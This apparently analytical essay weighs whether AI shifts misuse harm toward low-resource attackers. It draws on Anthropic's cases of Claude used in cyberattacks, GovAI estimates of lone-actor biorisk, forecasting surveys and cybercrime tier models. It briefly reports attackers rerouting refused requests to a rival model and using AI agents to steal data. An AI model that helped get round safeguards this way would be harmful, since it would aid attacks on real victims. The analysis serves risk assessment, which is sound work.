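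News reports made the cases sound more alarming than they were, and the filters more effective. McPhillips reports in the CNN story *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons* that the 30-day search found about 35 research efforts with potentially concerning activity, but Anthropic describes most of them as ordinary civilian science. Both that headline and the Associated Press headline, *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* (2026), use the word "blocked", but the filters did not stop the application on smallpox relatives, and the work on venoms and toxins went ahead largely unimpeded until Anthropic banned the accounts.

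### Individuals who do the work of a team

Anthropic describes people with few resources doing serious damage through computer crime. In the spring of 2026, a French-speaking activist working alone used Claude to attack European political parties, news organisations and think tanks. The activist tracked 42 targets and broke into at least 14 of them. The stolen data included records of party donors and members, a mailbox of 15,000 messages, and student applications, some from minors. The activist combined this data with tens of millions of records from earlier leaks and built a hidden website where anyone could look up supporters of the targeted political movement by name. The campaign lasted a month and used stolen access to AI, so other people paid for the computing.

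Criminals seeking money worked in similar ways. One suspected affiliate of ShinyHunters, a collective known for stealing data and demanding payment, broke into a software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. In one of the affiliate's thefts, AI agents, which can carry out many steps on their own, did nearly all of the work. Another Russian-speaking actor attacked about 30 AI companies in four days, repeating one successful method with small changes. The actor was trying to obtain an unreleased Claude model, but every attempt to obtain it failed.

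Anthropic concludes that "sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers" and that such campaigns would have needed many skilled people a year earlier. The cases are strong evidence that AI can replace a team's labour, but weaker evidence that it can replace skill, because Anthropic does not say what most of these people could do before they had AI. Two undergraduates in a Chinese-speaking espionage group had some relevant training, since they were studying computer and communication engineering and one had been an intern at a security company.

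Anthropic also observes that operators often did not understand the systems they had broken into and left the details to the AI. This is closer to what the argument describes, because someone who cannot follow what the AI is doing can still carry out an attack without having learned the skill.

None of the attacks depended on an entirely new kind of technique. Humans still chose the targets and decided how to profit, and in several of the most serious break-ins a person directed every step. The same report describes a suspected Russian state operation that used AI to rebuild its tools automatically whenever security software detected them. AI helped strong attackers as well as weak ones, so models of cyber risk have to include both.

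### Why computer crime has changed more than physical attacks

The main difference is that AI can carry out a computer crime but can only advise on a physical attack. An AI agent can search for a weakness, write the software to exploit it and copy the data. Someone who wants to build a bomb or grow a virus still has to obtain materials and do the work by hand, and laboratory trials have shown that much can go wrong even with good advice.

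An attacker also loses very little when a digital attack fails and can move on to the next target. With a 5% chance of success against each target, somebody who attacks 30 of them has a 79% chance of getting into at least one, if the results are independent. If an AI system let the attacker work through seven targets in the time that one used to take, it would produce seven times as many successful thefts, even with the same chance of success against each target. A bomber or gunman usually gets one attempt, which often ends in death or arrest, so faster planning makes the attack happen sooner but does not increase the number of attacks.

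Digital attackers also learn what works sooner than laboratory novices do. One of the ShinyHunters break-ins went from first access to bulk data theft in only hours. A novice may wait days to find out that an experiment has failed, and still not know why.

Many people would steal data for a ransom, far more than would kill strangers, and a thief who succeeds has a reason to do it again. Anthropic points out that AI lowers the cost of an attack while leaving the likely gain about the same, so criminals can now profit from targets that used to be too small. Most mass killings bring the attacker no income, so making them easier to plan does much less to attract new attackers.

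In a fraud case from the same report, a Chinese app studio used Claude to run more than 4,700 invented personalities on dating apps. These personalities talked to at least 25,000 people in two weeks in April 2026, but the studio still had to pay real people to appear on live video calls. In the conventional weapons cases, Claude similarly contributed software, analysis and paperwork. A small freelance team in Russia used it to write code for attack drones, but had to obtain and wire up the hardware itself.

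Computer crime therefore confirms part of the argument. When AI supplies an ability that many people want to use, some of them use it quickly, and one person can do what once took a team. But this does not carry over directly to mass killing, where willing people are much rarer and the work is physical. Laboratory robots that could follow an AI's instructions would reduce the physical work a person has to do, but would not make more people willing to kill. The harm also differs, since the victims of these thefts lost money and privacy, and none of the cases Anthropic describes is known to have killed anyone.

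### What companies can see

An AI company can observe only its own users, and sometimes only part of what they do. In Anthropic's first biological case, the scientists reached Claude through another firm's platform, which used a service that kept no record of their conversations. When Claude refused a request, the platform passed it to a competitor's model. Anthropic banned the accounts in May 2026, but the operator returned within days. Anthropic would have learned nothing if the scientists had run a downloaded model on their own computers. A careful lone attacker could do the same, so known cases probably overrepresent careless attackers.

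Anthropic also says that its cases "aren't typical misuse" and that it picked the most notable and novel ones. Readers therefore can't use them to work out how common misuse is or whether it is growing. If one report had five biological cases and the next had ten, misuse might have doubled, detection might have improved, or the company might have decided to publish more. A count of attempts per million users, compiled the same way each year, would be much more useful for estimating the attempt rate.

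The hardest problem is that nobody can observe what the same person would have done without AI. Anthropic tries to judge how much AI added to an operation, but it has no control group.

Even a large uplift in producing something does not always lead to harm. Anthropic found that a French advertising agency had used Claude to publish at least 8,913 articles in roughly 20 languages on about 70 fake news sites. Few people could have written so much without AI, but most of the articles Anthropic identified attracted little observable attention from real readers.

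### Whether AI has added deaths

By official counts, terrorists killed 57 people in Western countries in 2025. This is the upper limit on the deaths AI could have added to terrorism there that year, and it assumes that AI was essential to every attack, which is very unlikely. The limit excludes killings without a political motive and attacks in the rest of the world, where most victims of terrorism die and where groups such as Boko Haram use AI.

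European security services have not reported a sharp change either. *In Their Eyes* (Lecerf, Vlagyimirova et al., 2026) reviewed 41 official reports from 23 EU countries and found that the services regard the terrorist threat as persistent, not "fundamentally transformed". But most of those reports came out in 2025, so they would leave out much of what attackers have done with the latest models.

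Analysts who have studied AI specifically reach similar conclusions. *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats*, an article from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, says AI can make some terrorist activities more efficient and accessible, but finds "limited evidence" that it significantly enhances operational capability. Subrahmanian (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, expects AI to lower the barriers to propaganda, recruitment and planning, but not to transform terrorism quickly.

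These judgements are about ordinary terrorism, whereas the argument about low-resource attackers is mostly about rare catastrophes. The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* treats the first major AI-enabled cyber, biological or chemical terrorist attack as still to come. Two years without such an attack provide only limited reassurance, because by the 3/n rule for events that have not yet occurred, they rule out only rates above about 1.5 a year with 95% confidence.

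## Estimating deaths per year from lone actors with AI help

Nobody is known to have caused an epidemic with AI's help, so researchers cannot estimate deaths from such attacks by counting past ones. They have to estimate each step that leads to an attack and multiply the results. Righetti's GovAI model does this for lone actors who make a known virus, and estimates about 2,000 deaths a year without advanced AI help and 14,000 with it. Both figures are very uncertain, mainly because nobody knows how many people would try.

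### What counts as AI help

The model compares a baseline with a scenario in which AI passes two tests. The first is a randomised trial in which 100 science graduates have three months to make a known virus in a laboratory. AI passes if it raises the share who succeed by ten percentage points, for example from 1% to 11%. In the second, graduates use AI to plan an attack in two weeks, and AI passes if a panel of national security specialists rates the plans at least 7 out of 9 on average. Teams with only the internet averaged 3.5 in a 2023 study. Righetti leaves safeguards out of the scenario to show how much they would be worth.

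The estimate of 14,000 deaths is therefore for a hypothetical AI system. The models in the Active Site trial showed no sign of passing the first test, although newer ones might do better.

### The six estimates

Righetti first estimates how many people have the relevant education and could afford the equipment. American universities award about 2,600 suitable biology doctorates a year. Graduates can work for up to 45 years, but Righetti counts only the equivalent of 16 years of recent graduates, because universities used to award fewer of these doctorates and old skills go out of date. About 60% of them could afford the equipment, and the world has about 3.5 times as many such people as the United States. Multiplying these figures gives 87,000 biologists, but Righetti settles on 150,000 after checking private sources. Similar calculations give 20 million people with a bachelor's degree in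 science or engineering and 200 million others.

Only some of these people could make a virus, even in a working laboratory with no police interference. Righetti's survey of experts and superforecasters implied a success rate of about 11% for biologists and 1% for science graduates, after allowing for how soon people give up. Righetti kept the 1% but raised the biologists' figure to 20%, closer to the 55–75% that another panel gave highly skilled people. Righetti also made a rough check using error rates in other technical work, which gave 13% for biologists but only 0.02% for graduates, one-fiftieth of the 1% used in the model.

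Someone who could do the laboratory work might still fail to get materials, set up a laboratory at home, avoid the police or release the virus. If each of these four tasks had a 30% chance of failure, 24% of people would manage all four. Righetti started from about 20% for novices in general and adjusted this upwards, because anyone who could do the laboratory work would probably be unusually capable. One reviewer of the model objected that someone good at the science may be terrible at security.

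The attempt rate, which Righetti estimated by comparing it with other rare crimes and past weapons cases, then gives the number of attacks. Righetti multiplies three probabilities to estimate the chance that an attack would cause an epidemic: a 40% chance that any known virus design could cause one, a 50% chance that the attacker would pick a suitable design, and an 80% chance that the virus would then spread. The result is 16%, which the model rounds up to 20%.

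Righetti bases the number of deaths mainly on natural epidemics. Most estimates of the average are between 1 million and 4.5 million, but they fall to between 0.4 million and 1.1 million without the rare outbreaks that kill more than 100 million people. The model uses 2.5 million, with a 90% range of 0.1 million to 10 million.

This table gives the central values, with an arrow where AI changes them.

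| | Laboratory biologists | Science graduates | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Could make a virus in a laboratory | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
| Would overcome the practical obstacles | 67% | 33% | 33% |
| Would try in a given year, per million | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |
| Attack becomes an epidemic | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Deaths in an epidemic | 2.5 million | 2.5 million | 2.5 million |

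In Righetti's estimate, passing the planning test has no effect on the practical success rate. Righetti assumes that better planning would roughly offset the lower average ability of people who master the laboratory work with AI, compared with those who managed it without.

### The operational figure

The GovAI summary table labels 67%, 33% and 33% as the share who "would still be caught or stopped". Elsewhere, the same report gives almost the same figures, 65%, 26% and 26%, as the share who would succeed. If the figures were failure rates, biologists would be twice as likely to fail as novices, but Righetti explains that they should do better because they have more plausible reasons for what they are doing.

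The number of people able to carry out an attack also fits better if the figures are success rates. Multiplying the central values then gives 152,000 people without AI and 1.4 million with it, compared with 278,000 and 2.8 million if the figures are failure rates. The model's own results, 89,000 and 981,000, are closer to the first pair. The label in the summary table is almost certainly a mistake.

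Righetti also describes raising the novices' success rate to 50%, but no table uses that number. At 50%, the annual chance of an epidemic with AI would be about 2%.

### Results

Because every estimate is uncertain, Righetti ran a simulation that picked a random value from each estimate's range, multiplied the values together, and repeated this 100,000 times. The table shows the medians, with the 90% ranges in brackets.

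| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| People able to attack | 89,000 (23,000–405,000) | 981,000 (206,000–4.87 million) |
| Annual chance of an epidemic | 0.15% (0.02–1.4%) | 1.05% (0.15–12.75%) |
| Deaths per year | 2,000 (146–35,000) | 14,000 (1,200–305,000) |

An annual chance of 0.15% means an epidemic about once every 670 years, and 1.05% means one about every 95 years. The number of people able to attack grows elevenfold, but the chance of an epidemic only sevenfold, because most of the newly able people belong to groups that are less likely to try.

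In a third scenario, AI or another technology also helps attackers find more dangerous viruses. The chance of an epidemic rises only slightly, to 1.3% a year, but estimated deaths rise to 52,000 a year (4,000–985,000), because Righetti assumes the average epidemic would then kill 10 million people.

### The risk from each group

The GovAI report does not break down the risk of an epidemic by group, but each group's risk can be calculated from the central values. For biologists without AI, 150,000 people × 20% × 67% gives 20,100 who could carry out an attack. At 0.3 attempts per million people per year, they would carry out 0.006 attacks a year, or one about every 166 years. One attack in five becomes an epidemic, so the annual chance of an epidemic is 0.12%.

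| | Annual chance without AI | Share of the risk | Annual chance with AI | Share of the risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biologists | 0.12% | 70% | 0.24% | 18% |
| Science graduates | 0.04% | 23% | 0.87% | 63% |
| Others | 0.01% | 8% | 0.26% | 19% |
| Total | 0.17% | | 1.4% | |

Without AI, most of the risk comes from 150,000 specialists. With AI, science graduates account for over 60% of the risk, and even people with no scientific degree account for slightly more than the biologists. Using 65% and 26% instead of 67% and 33% lowers the totals to 0.16% and 1.1% but hardly changes each group's share.

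The model therefore supports the claim that AI would shift the danger from experts to novices, but only among lone actors and only if AI passes the laboratory test. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* recommends modelling uplift separately for each kind of attacker. In the table, AI doubles the biologists' contribution and multiplies the graduates' by 22, a difference that an average for the whole population would hide.

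### Medians and averages

Multiplying the GovAI central values by hand gives totals of 0.17% and 1.4%, higher than the simulation's medians of 0.15% and 1.05%, because several of those values are closer to averages than to medians. For example, if two quantities are each equally likely to be 1, 10 or 100, each has a median of 10 and an average of 37. Their product has a median of 100 but an average of 1,369, because there is a small chance that both are high.

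Righetti calls the estimates of 2,000 deaths a year without AI and 14,000 with it "expected deaths", but they are medians, so half of the simulated results were higher and half were lower. Expected harm is an average, and here a few very bad outcomes raise the average far above the median. If the results follow a lognormal distribution, a common shape for skewed quantities, the published medians and ranges imply averages of about 8,000 deaths a year without AI and 58,000 with it. AI would then add about 50,000 expected deaths a year, about four times the 12,000 that Righetti reports.

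The correction is rough because it depends on the exact shape of the distribution. But it shows that the headline figure of 14,000 is close to what someone would get by ignoring the worst possibilities, so it is not a cautious upper estimate.

### Whether AI would double the attempt rate

AI raises the total in the model partly because Righetti assumes that it doubles the attempt rate of science graduates and others, since more people might try if they knew that AI greatly improved their chances. Without this doubling, the annual chance of an epidemic with AI is about 0.8% instead of 1.4%. Nearly half of the increase from AI under the central values therefore depends on this assumption.

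The two effects reinforce each other. When Righetti raised only the graduates' laboratory success rate, to 10%, the median stayed below 10,000 deaths a year. When Righetti raised only their attempt rate, to one per million, it stayed below 33,000. With both changes, the median passed 100,000.

Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, propose a similar model that assumes a fixed number of attempts per year and that AI affects the risk only by changing how much time an attacker needs. They acknowledge that some of their assumptions are false, but say that developers can make all of them conservative. A conservative number of attempts would be high enough to include anyone whom AI might tempt to try.

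Some increase in attempts seems likely if it becomes widely known that the graduates' chance of success has risen elevenfold. Righetti's numbers could justify a larger increase. In the model, biologists are twenty times as likely as graduates to succeed in the laboratory and ten times as likely to try. If the difference in success fully explained the difference in attempts, an elevenfold improvement would raise the graduates' attempt rate about sixfold.

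But biologists may think of such an attack mainly because they work with microbes, and an AI tutor would not change what graduates think about all day. Would-be attackers would also have to learn that AI could help, and believe it. One reviewer of the model expected attempts to rise in every group, most among science graduates, while another considered an increase and rejected it as too speculative. The direction of Righetti's adjustment is reasonable, but the factor of two is a guess, and 0.8% deserves as much attention as 1.4%.

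### From a laboratory trial to real attackers

The rise in the graduates' laboratory success rate from 1% to 11% is also open to question. Righetti takes the ten percentage points directly from the imagined trial, whose participants would have a working laboratory, up to $100,000 to spend and a reward for success. Most of them would presumably stay for the full three months, but Righetti estimates that only about a third of real attackers who last one month would last three.

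If only that third gained the ten points, the graduates' success rate would rise to about 4%, and the total with AI would fall from 1.4% to about 0.8%. If the attempt rates also stayed the same, the total would be about 0.5%. But people who kept trying for more than three months might gain more than ten points, and AI might persuade some people not to give up.

Clymer and colleagues handle this step more carefully. They ask experts how long attackers would keep trying and how the chance of success grows with time, then average the chance of success over attackers who give up at different points. The same method shows how much safeguards help, because trying to get around them takes time that attackers could otherwise spend on the attack. Their paper explains the method but does not estimate the actual risk.

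### What the reviewers thought

Six experts and five superforecasters reviewed the GovAI model in March and April 2025. Each reviewer gave their own range for every number in the model and then an overall estimate, which could differ from what their numbers implied. The experts included Gary Ackerman, a terrorism researcher, and Kathleen Vogel, who has written sceptically about biological threats.

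| | Righetti | All 11 reviewers | Six experts only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual chance without AI | 0.15% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Annual chance with AI | 1.05% | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| Deaths per year without AI | 2,000 | 2,000 | 5,000 |
| Deaths per year with AI | 14,000 | 8,000 | 7,000 |

The agreement is weaker support for the model than it looks. The reviewers had read a draft containing Righetti's reasoning and numbers, which probably pulled their answers towards those numbers. They also disagreed widely with each other, which their medians don't show. For some estimates, one reviewer's whole 90% range lay above another's.

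Medians can also be inconsistent with one another. Among the six experts, the median chance of an epidemic triples with AI, but the median number of deaths rises by only 40%. This can happen because the median answer to each question may come from a different expert. So the experts' figures are a poor guide to how many deaths AI would add.

The result for novices depends heavily on the assumption that an epidemic would kill 2.5 million people whoever started it. A reviewer expected biologists to be able to cause 100 to 1,000 times as much harm as science graduates, for instance by choosing a more dangerous virus and handling it properly. If epidemics started by non-biologists killed 25,000 people on average, a hundredth as many, biologists would account for about 95% of the deaths even with AI. AI would then roughly double total deaths, mostly by helping biologists, instead of multiplying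 them by eight.

A hundredfold difference seems too large for a contagious virus that is already spreading, since its later course depends little on who released it, though the choice of virus could still matter considerably. Both groups of reviewers also thought the chance of an attack growing into an epidemic varied with the attacker's training, whereas Righetti used 20% for all attackers.

Other objections concerned the effect of AI. One reviewer did not expect AI to solve the technical problems for a lone actor, and another thought that the cost of equipment and materials would limit any increase. A third thought that AI might have a stronger effect on biological threats than others believed.

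Righetti warned the reviewers about the multiple-stage fallacy, which biases estimates in the opposite direction. People who break an event into many steps often give each step a modest probability, forgetting that someone who has passed the early steps is more likely to pass the later ones. Multiplying these probabilities then gives too low an estimate. Underestimating each of five probabilities by a third would make the result more than seven times too small.

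### Forecasts of epidemics that people cause

In the larger survey that Righetti used for the attempt rate and laboratory success, *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) also asked about the total risk. The 46 experts and 22 superforecasters estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert gave 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on a written test about troubleshooting experiments.

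The survey's 0.3% is twice Righetti's baseline for lone actors, but the two figures measure different things. The survey's figure should be higher because it includes laboratory accidents and attackers of every kind, though leaving out epidemics with 10,000 to 100,000 deaths should lower it.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, a summary of the survey, adds that the superforecasters gave similar answers. Most participants did not expect AI to match the virologists until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025.

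The experts were also asked to imagine that AI enabled half of all non-experts to make a flu virus. Their median estimate was 1.25%, lower than for the written test, although making a virus would be much more direct evidence of danger. In the GovAI model, a 50% laboratory success rate among science graduates would by itself produce an annual chance of about 4%. Either the experts thought novices' skill mattered much less than the model implies, or they did not think through each scenario in the same way.

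They expected safeguards to remove most of the added risk. If AI companies protected their models against attempts to bypass safeguards, and the law required DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders, their estimate fell from 1.25% to 0.4%, close to the baseline.

The Forecasting Research Institute later put a similar question to 77 forecasters, this time also counting outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage. The median was again 0.3%, even though AI had by then passed the virology test that the earlier forecasters had expected to raise it to 1.5%. The two groups included different people, so the result doesn't show that any individual forecaster changed their mind. Still, it suggests that what forecasters say about a hypothetical breakthrough is a poor predictor of what they will think once it happens.

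After learning the results of the Active Site trial, 65 of the 77 answered again. Nine raised their estimate, 26 lowered it and 30 left it unchanged. The group's median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Their median would be 0.7% if a future trial found fivefold uplift, and 1.3% if half the participants succeeded.

These forecasters expected 7% of novices with AI to complete the tasks in a 2026 trial and 11% in 2030. Earlier forecasts give little reason to rely on such numbers. Forecasters expected AI to reach its level on the written virology test at least five years later than it did, but they overestimated how much AI would help people in the laboratory. The original answers of the 77 also varied widely. A quarter put the risk of an outbreak at 0.005% or less, while another quarter put it at least 200 times as high, at 1% or more.

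### If fewer people would try

The attempt rate is the least certain number in the GovAI model. For biologists and science graduates, the top of Righetti's 90% range is a hundred times the bottom. The range for deaths is equally wide, but the attempt rate is harder to estimate because nobody has a record of people who tried to start an epidemic, while centuries of natural epidemics provide evidence about deaths.

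The next table shows the annual chance of an epidemic, recalculated from the central values with different attempt rates. The bottom row uses the much lower rate from the GovAI appendix.

| Attempt rates | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| As in the model | 0.17% | 1.4% |
| Ten times lower for biologists only | 0.06% | 1.2% |
| Ten times lower for everyone else only | 0.13% | 0.35% |
| Ten times lower for all | 0.02% | 0.14% |
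| 0.001 per million for all, with no increase from AI | 0.003% | 0.03% |

The estimate of the present danger depends most on the biologists' attempt rate. If that rate were ten times lower, this baseline would fall by more than 60%. With AI, the same change would hardly affect the estimate, which would depend mainly on how many science graduates and others would try. Evidence about past attacks by experts such as Bruce Ivins is therefore of little use for estimating the danger from novices with AI.

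In the bottom row, even an AI system that passed both tests would lead to an epidemic only about once every 3,500 years, compared with about once every 73 years at the model's own attempt rates.

The ratio between the two columns varies less than the figures themselves. AI multiplies the risk by between 7 and 18 in every row except the one where only non-biologists are less willing, where it multiplies the risk by about 3. The model therefore provides stronger evidence that such an AI system would greatly increase the danger from lone actors than it does for any particular number of deaths.

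### Using the estimates to make decisions

Righetti concludes that the risk "demands action, but not overreaction", and recommends safeguards that target misuse while preserving AI's benefits for science and medicine. The GovAI report values the 12,000 added deaths at about $100 billion a year, using $8.75 million per death, in line with US government practice. It also mentions a value of $3 million per death, based on data from both rich and poor countries, which would reduce the total to $36 billion. Choosing between these values is a moral judgment that better evidence about AI or terrorism would not settle.

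Righetti also argues that the scenario would meet OpenAI's threshold of thousands of deaths or grave injuries. The comparison is loose because the 12,000 deaths are an average over many possible years, and nobody would die in most of them.

These estimates are uncertain but good enough for some decisions. Even in the bottom row of the last table, AI would add about 640 expected deaths a year at 2.5 million deaths per epidemic, a loss of $5.6 billion at Righetti's higher value. A safeguard that cost $1 billion a year and prevented half of those deaths would therefore be worthwhile in every row.

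More expensive measures are harder to judge. Suppose a ban on releasing the most capable AI models for download would cost $50 billion a year in lost benefits and prevent all of the added deaths. With the model's attempt rates, AI would add about 30,000 deaths a year, worth about $260 billion, and the ban would be well worth its cost. If the attempt rates were all ten times lower, preventing the deaths would be worth only $26 billion, and the ban would cost more than it was worth. Laboratory trials cannot show which attempt rates are right, because they measure what people can do and not how many would try.

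## Whether many weak attackers or a few strong ones account for most of the expected harm

The argument's fifth premise is that low-resource attackers account for most of the expected harm from AI misuse. Better estimates for lone actors could not settle this, because organisations and states can use AI too and the GovAI model does not include them.

Suppose that lone attackers with simple weapons succeed once a year and kill ten people each time, while an organisation succeeds once a century and kills a million. The lone attackers cause ten expected deaths a year and the organisation causes 10,000. AI could change these totals by changing how often attacks succeed or how many people each one kills.

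| Effect of AI | Lone attackers, deaths per year | Organisation, deaths per year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 10,000 |
| Lone attackers succeed ten times as often | 100 | 10,000 |
| One in 100 of the lone attackers' successes kills a million people | 10,010 | 10,000 |
| The organisation succeeds 10% more often | 10 | 11,000 |

If their attacks stayed the same size, the lone attackers would have to succeed almost three times a day to match the organisation's expected harm. They can realistically account for most of the expected harm only if AI also raises the maximum damage they can do, in which case one catastrophe in every hundred successes is enough.

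The premise is about the harm that AI adds, so the bottom row is important. Making lone attackers ten times as successful adds 90 deaths a year, while making the organisation 10% more successful adds 1,000.

### The sizes of past attacks

Real attacks vary widely in size, and the largest are so rare that their frequency is hard to estimate. In *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, Clauset and Woodard (2013) tried to estimate it for attacks as deadly as the one on September 11, 2001. By the count they used, that attack killed 2,749 people in New York. The next deadliest in their data, a coordinated truck bombing in Sinjar, Iraq, in 2007, killed about 500.

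They took 13,274 deadly attacks worldwide between 1968 and 2007 and removed the New York attack. They then fitted a curve to the attacks that killed at least ten people, to see how quickly attacks become rarer as deaths rise. A few large attacks can change such a curve a lot, so they repeated the fitting 10,000 times on random samples from the record. On average, the curves gave each attack a chance of about one in 37,000 of killing at least 2,749 people. Over 13,274 attacks, the expected number of attacks that deadly is 0.36, and the chance of at least one is about 30%.

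Other ways of fitting the data gave estimates between 11% and 35%. September 11 was nearly six times as deadly as any other attack in the data, but it was not so unlikely that analysts could leave it out of their averages as a fluke.

The curve behind the 30% estimate is a power law, in which the number of attacks that kill x people is proportional to 1/x^2.4. Each tenfold rise in the minimum number of deaths makes attacks about 25 times rarer. If the curve held at every size, attacks with at least ten deaths would be distributed like this:

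| Minimum deaths | Share of these attacks | Share of the deaths they cause |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | One in 25 | 40% |
| 1,000 | One in 630 | 16% |
| 1 million | One in 10 million | 1% |

An average from a short record will usually be too low, because the record will usually lack the largest attacks. The average will jump when one occurs. Multiplying the average death toll of past lone attacks by a forecast of future attempts has the same problem.

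How much the largest attacks matter depends on the exponent. Clauset and Woodard found an exponent of 1.93 for attacks in which the attacker and target came from different countries. Below 2, each larger size of attack contributes more expected deaths than the last, so the total depends mainly on the largest possible attack. A modest drop in the exponent, from 2.4 to 1.93, is therefore enough to make attacks with a million deaths most of the total rather than a minor part of it.

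Heavy tails do not by themselves favour the view that a few strong attackers matter most. If the severity of every attack is drawn from the same distribution, more attacks by anyone mean more catastrophes. Clauset and Woodard also forecast the chance of another attack as deadly as September 11 between 2012 and 2021. The chance was 4–12% with 400 deadly attacks a year worldwide, 19–46% with 2,000, and 64–94% with 10,000.

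*The developmental dynamics of terrorist organizations* (Clauset and Gleditsch, 2009) found that the deadliness of an attack did not depend on the size or experience of the organisation behind it. Larger organisations killed more people because they attacked more often. This is the best historical support for the idea that the number of attackers matters more than their strength. But even a small organisation has several members and some shared resources, so the finding may not extend to a novice working alone.

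The forecasts also assume that the future resembles the past. Paddock (2013), in *Editorial*, reports that other statisticians questioned whether terrorist attacks are independent of one another and follow a single distribution. *Discussion of "Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events"* (2014) objects to predicting rare events from history alone.

AI could break the assumption by making biological attacks more common. Clauset and Woodard note that unconventional weapons have a heavier tail than guns, knives and explosives, but that the rarity of chemical and biological attacks at every size outweighs this. If biological attacks became more common, a curve fitted to the old mix of weapons would underestimate the danger.

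### Nine models of computer crime

In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) examined whether AI helps weak attackers more than strong ones. They modelled nine kinds of cyberattack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable state agencies. For each kind, they estimated the number of attackers, how often each one attacks, how likely an attack is to succeed, and how much damage a successful attack does. They compared attackers with little or no AI to attackers with the best AI of October 2025, and to attackers with a hypothetical AI that could solve every task in two tests of hacking skill.

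The October 2025 AI increased the expected damage in seven of the nine cases. Amateur phishing had the largest proportional increase, because AI could write personalised emails and gather information about the targets. Otherwise, the increase did not consistently depend on the attackers' skill. None of the four factors explained most of the increase across the nine models, although the number of attempts per attacker was never the largest contributor.

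Murray and colleagues also looked for signs that AI lets attackers move from small victims to larger, better defended ones, which would raise the maximum damage they could do. They found no clear sign of this for ransomware, in which criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment. AI drew more attackers towards small businesses but hardly any more towards large ones. For attacks on infrastructure, the number of attackers grew more for large targets than for small ones, but the number of successful attacks grew less.

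The lack of a pattern might only reflect poor estimates. Nine human experts provided numbers for one of the nine models, ransomware against small and medium-sized businesses. For the other eight, the researchers used an AI model to simulate various experts. Where both made estimates, the humans expected much larger increases, sometimes more than ten times as large. In the two cases where AI seemed to reduce the damage, part of the reduction came from the simulated experts giving narrower ranges than the original data. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers to make decisions.

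The estimates also predate the 2026 campaigns in which, as WDBO reported, lone individuals created threats that Anthropic said would not have been possible a year earlier. Even a clear pattern would only show proportional increases, so finding out who causes most of the added damage also requires knowing how much damage each kind of attacker caused before the increase.

### Attacker tiers

In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) make that calculation for computer crime. For each of ten types of crime, they multiply the number of attempts per year by the chance of success and the harm from each success, with and without AI, and then add up the differences. They sort attackers into five tiers, from low-skill criminals to states.

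They assume, for example, that AI adds 20% to the 80 million phishing attempts made each year, that 12% of the extra attempts succeed, and that each success costs the victim $10,000. Under these assumptions, the added harm is $19.2 billion a year. The table gives their totals for public access to an AI model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026.

| Tier | Typical crimes | Harm without AI, $ billion a year | Harm added by AI, $ billion a year | Share of added harm |
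|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Phishing, simple malware | 120 | 26.4 | 39% |
| 2 | Email fraud, ransomware against small firms | 140 | 23.3 | 34% |
| 3 | Ransomware and data theft against large firms | 150 | 18.0 | 27% |
| 4 and 5 | Attacks on hardened targets and critical infrastructure | 90 | 0.3 | Under 1% |

The two lowest tiers account for 73% of the added harm, which seems to confirm the fifth premise for computer crime, but Anterola and colleagues call this dominance a modelling choice, not an independent finding. They chose the figures for each crime so that the harm without AI would add up to $500 billion, a rough estimate of the world total.

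They also assume that AI gives little help to the most capable attackers. In tiers 4 and 5 they count mainly the attempts of less skilled newcomers, most of whom fail. If AI instead increased the harm from these two tiers by more than 35%, tiers 1 and 2 would account for less than half of the added harm. An increase that large seems possible, because AI has helped with espionage as well as petty fraud.

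Anterola and colleagues leave out defenders' use of AI, which they believe is most advanced against common crimes such as phishing. If defensive AI prevented three-quarters of the added harm from tiers 1 and 2, those tiers' share would fall from 73% to 40%.

Restricting access to the AI model would have a similar effect. Anterola and colleagues guess that vetting customers would remove 99.9% of the added harm from tier 1 but only 91% from tier 5, because spies can pose as legitimate users. Total added harm would fall from $67.9 billion to about $0.3 billion, and the share from tiers 1 and 2 would fall to 45%. Weak attackers may therefore account for most of the added harm only when the company doesn't screen its users.

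The number of attackers may eventually matter less than it does now. Anterola and colleagues point out that if AI could carry out whole attacks by itself, one person could launch orders of magnitude more attempts than today. The volume of attacks would then depend on how many AI agents each attacker could afford to run, which would favour criminals and states with money.

### From computer crime to biological weapons

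Anterola and colleagues define four tiers for biological attacks: novices with basic science training, people with roughly a master's degree, expert teams with a laboratory, and state programmes. They do not estimate the number of attempts or deaths for any tier because they consider the evidence too thin.

AI does little to make the physical steps of a biological attack easier, and those steps are a bigger obstacle for novices than for expert teams. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a novice has a 1% chance of getting the knowledge right and a 5% chance of managing the physical work. An attack requires both, so the novice's overall chance of success is 0.05%. For an expert team the chances are 40% and 80%, or 32% overall. If AI raises the chance of getting the knowledge right to 90% for both, the novice's chance of success rises to 4.5% and the team's to 72%.

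AI has made the novice 90 times as likely to succeed, and the team only a little more than twice as likely. But it has added 40 successes per hundred attempts by teams, and only about 4.5 per hundred by novices. If successful attacks by either are equally deadly, novices account for most of the added harm only if they make more than nine attempts for each one by a team. If a team's successful attack kills ten times as many people as a novice's, novices must make more than 90 attempts for each one by a team.

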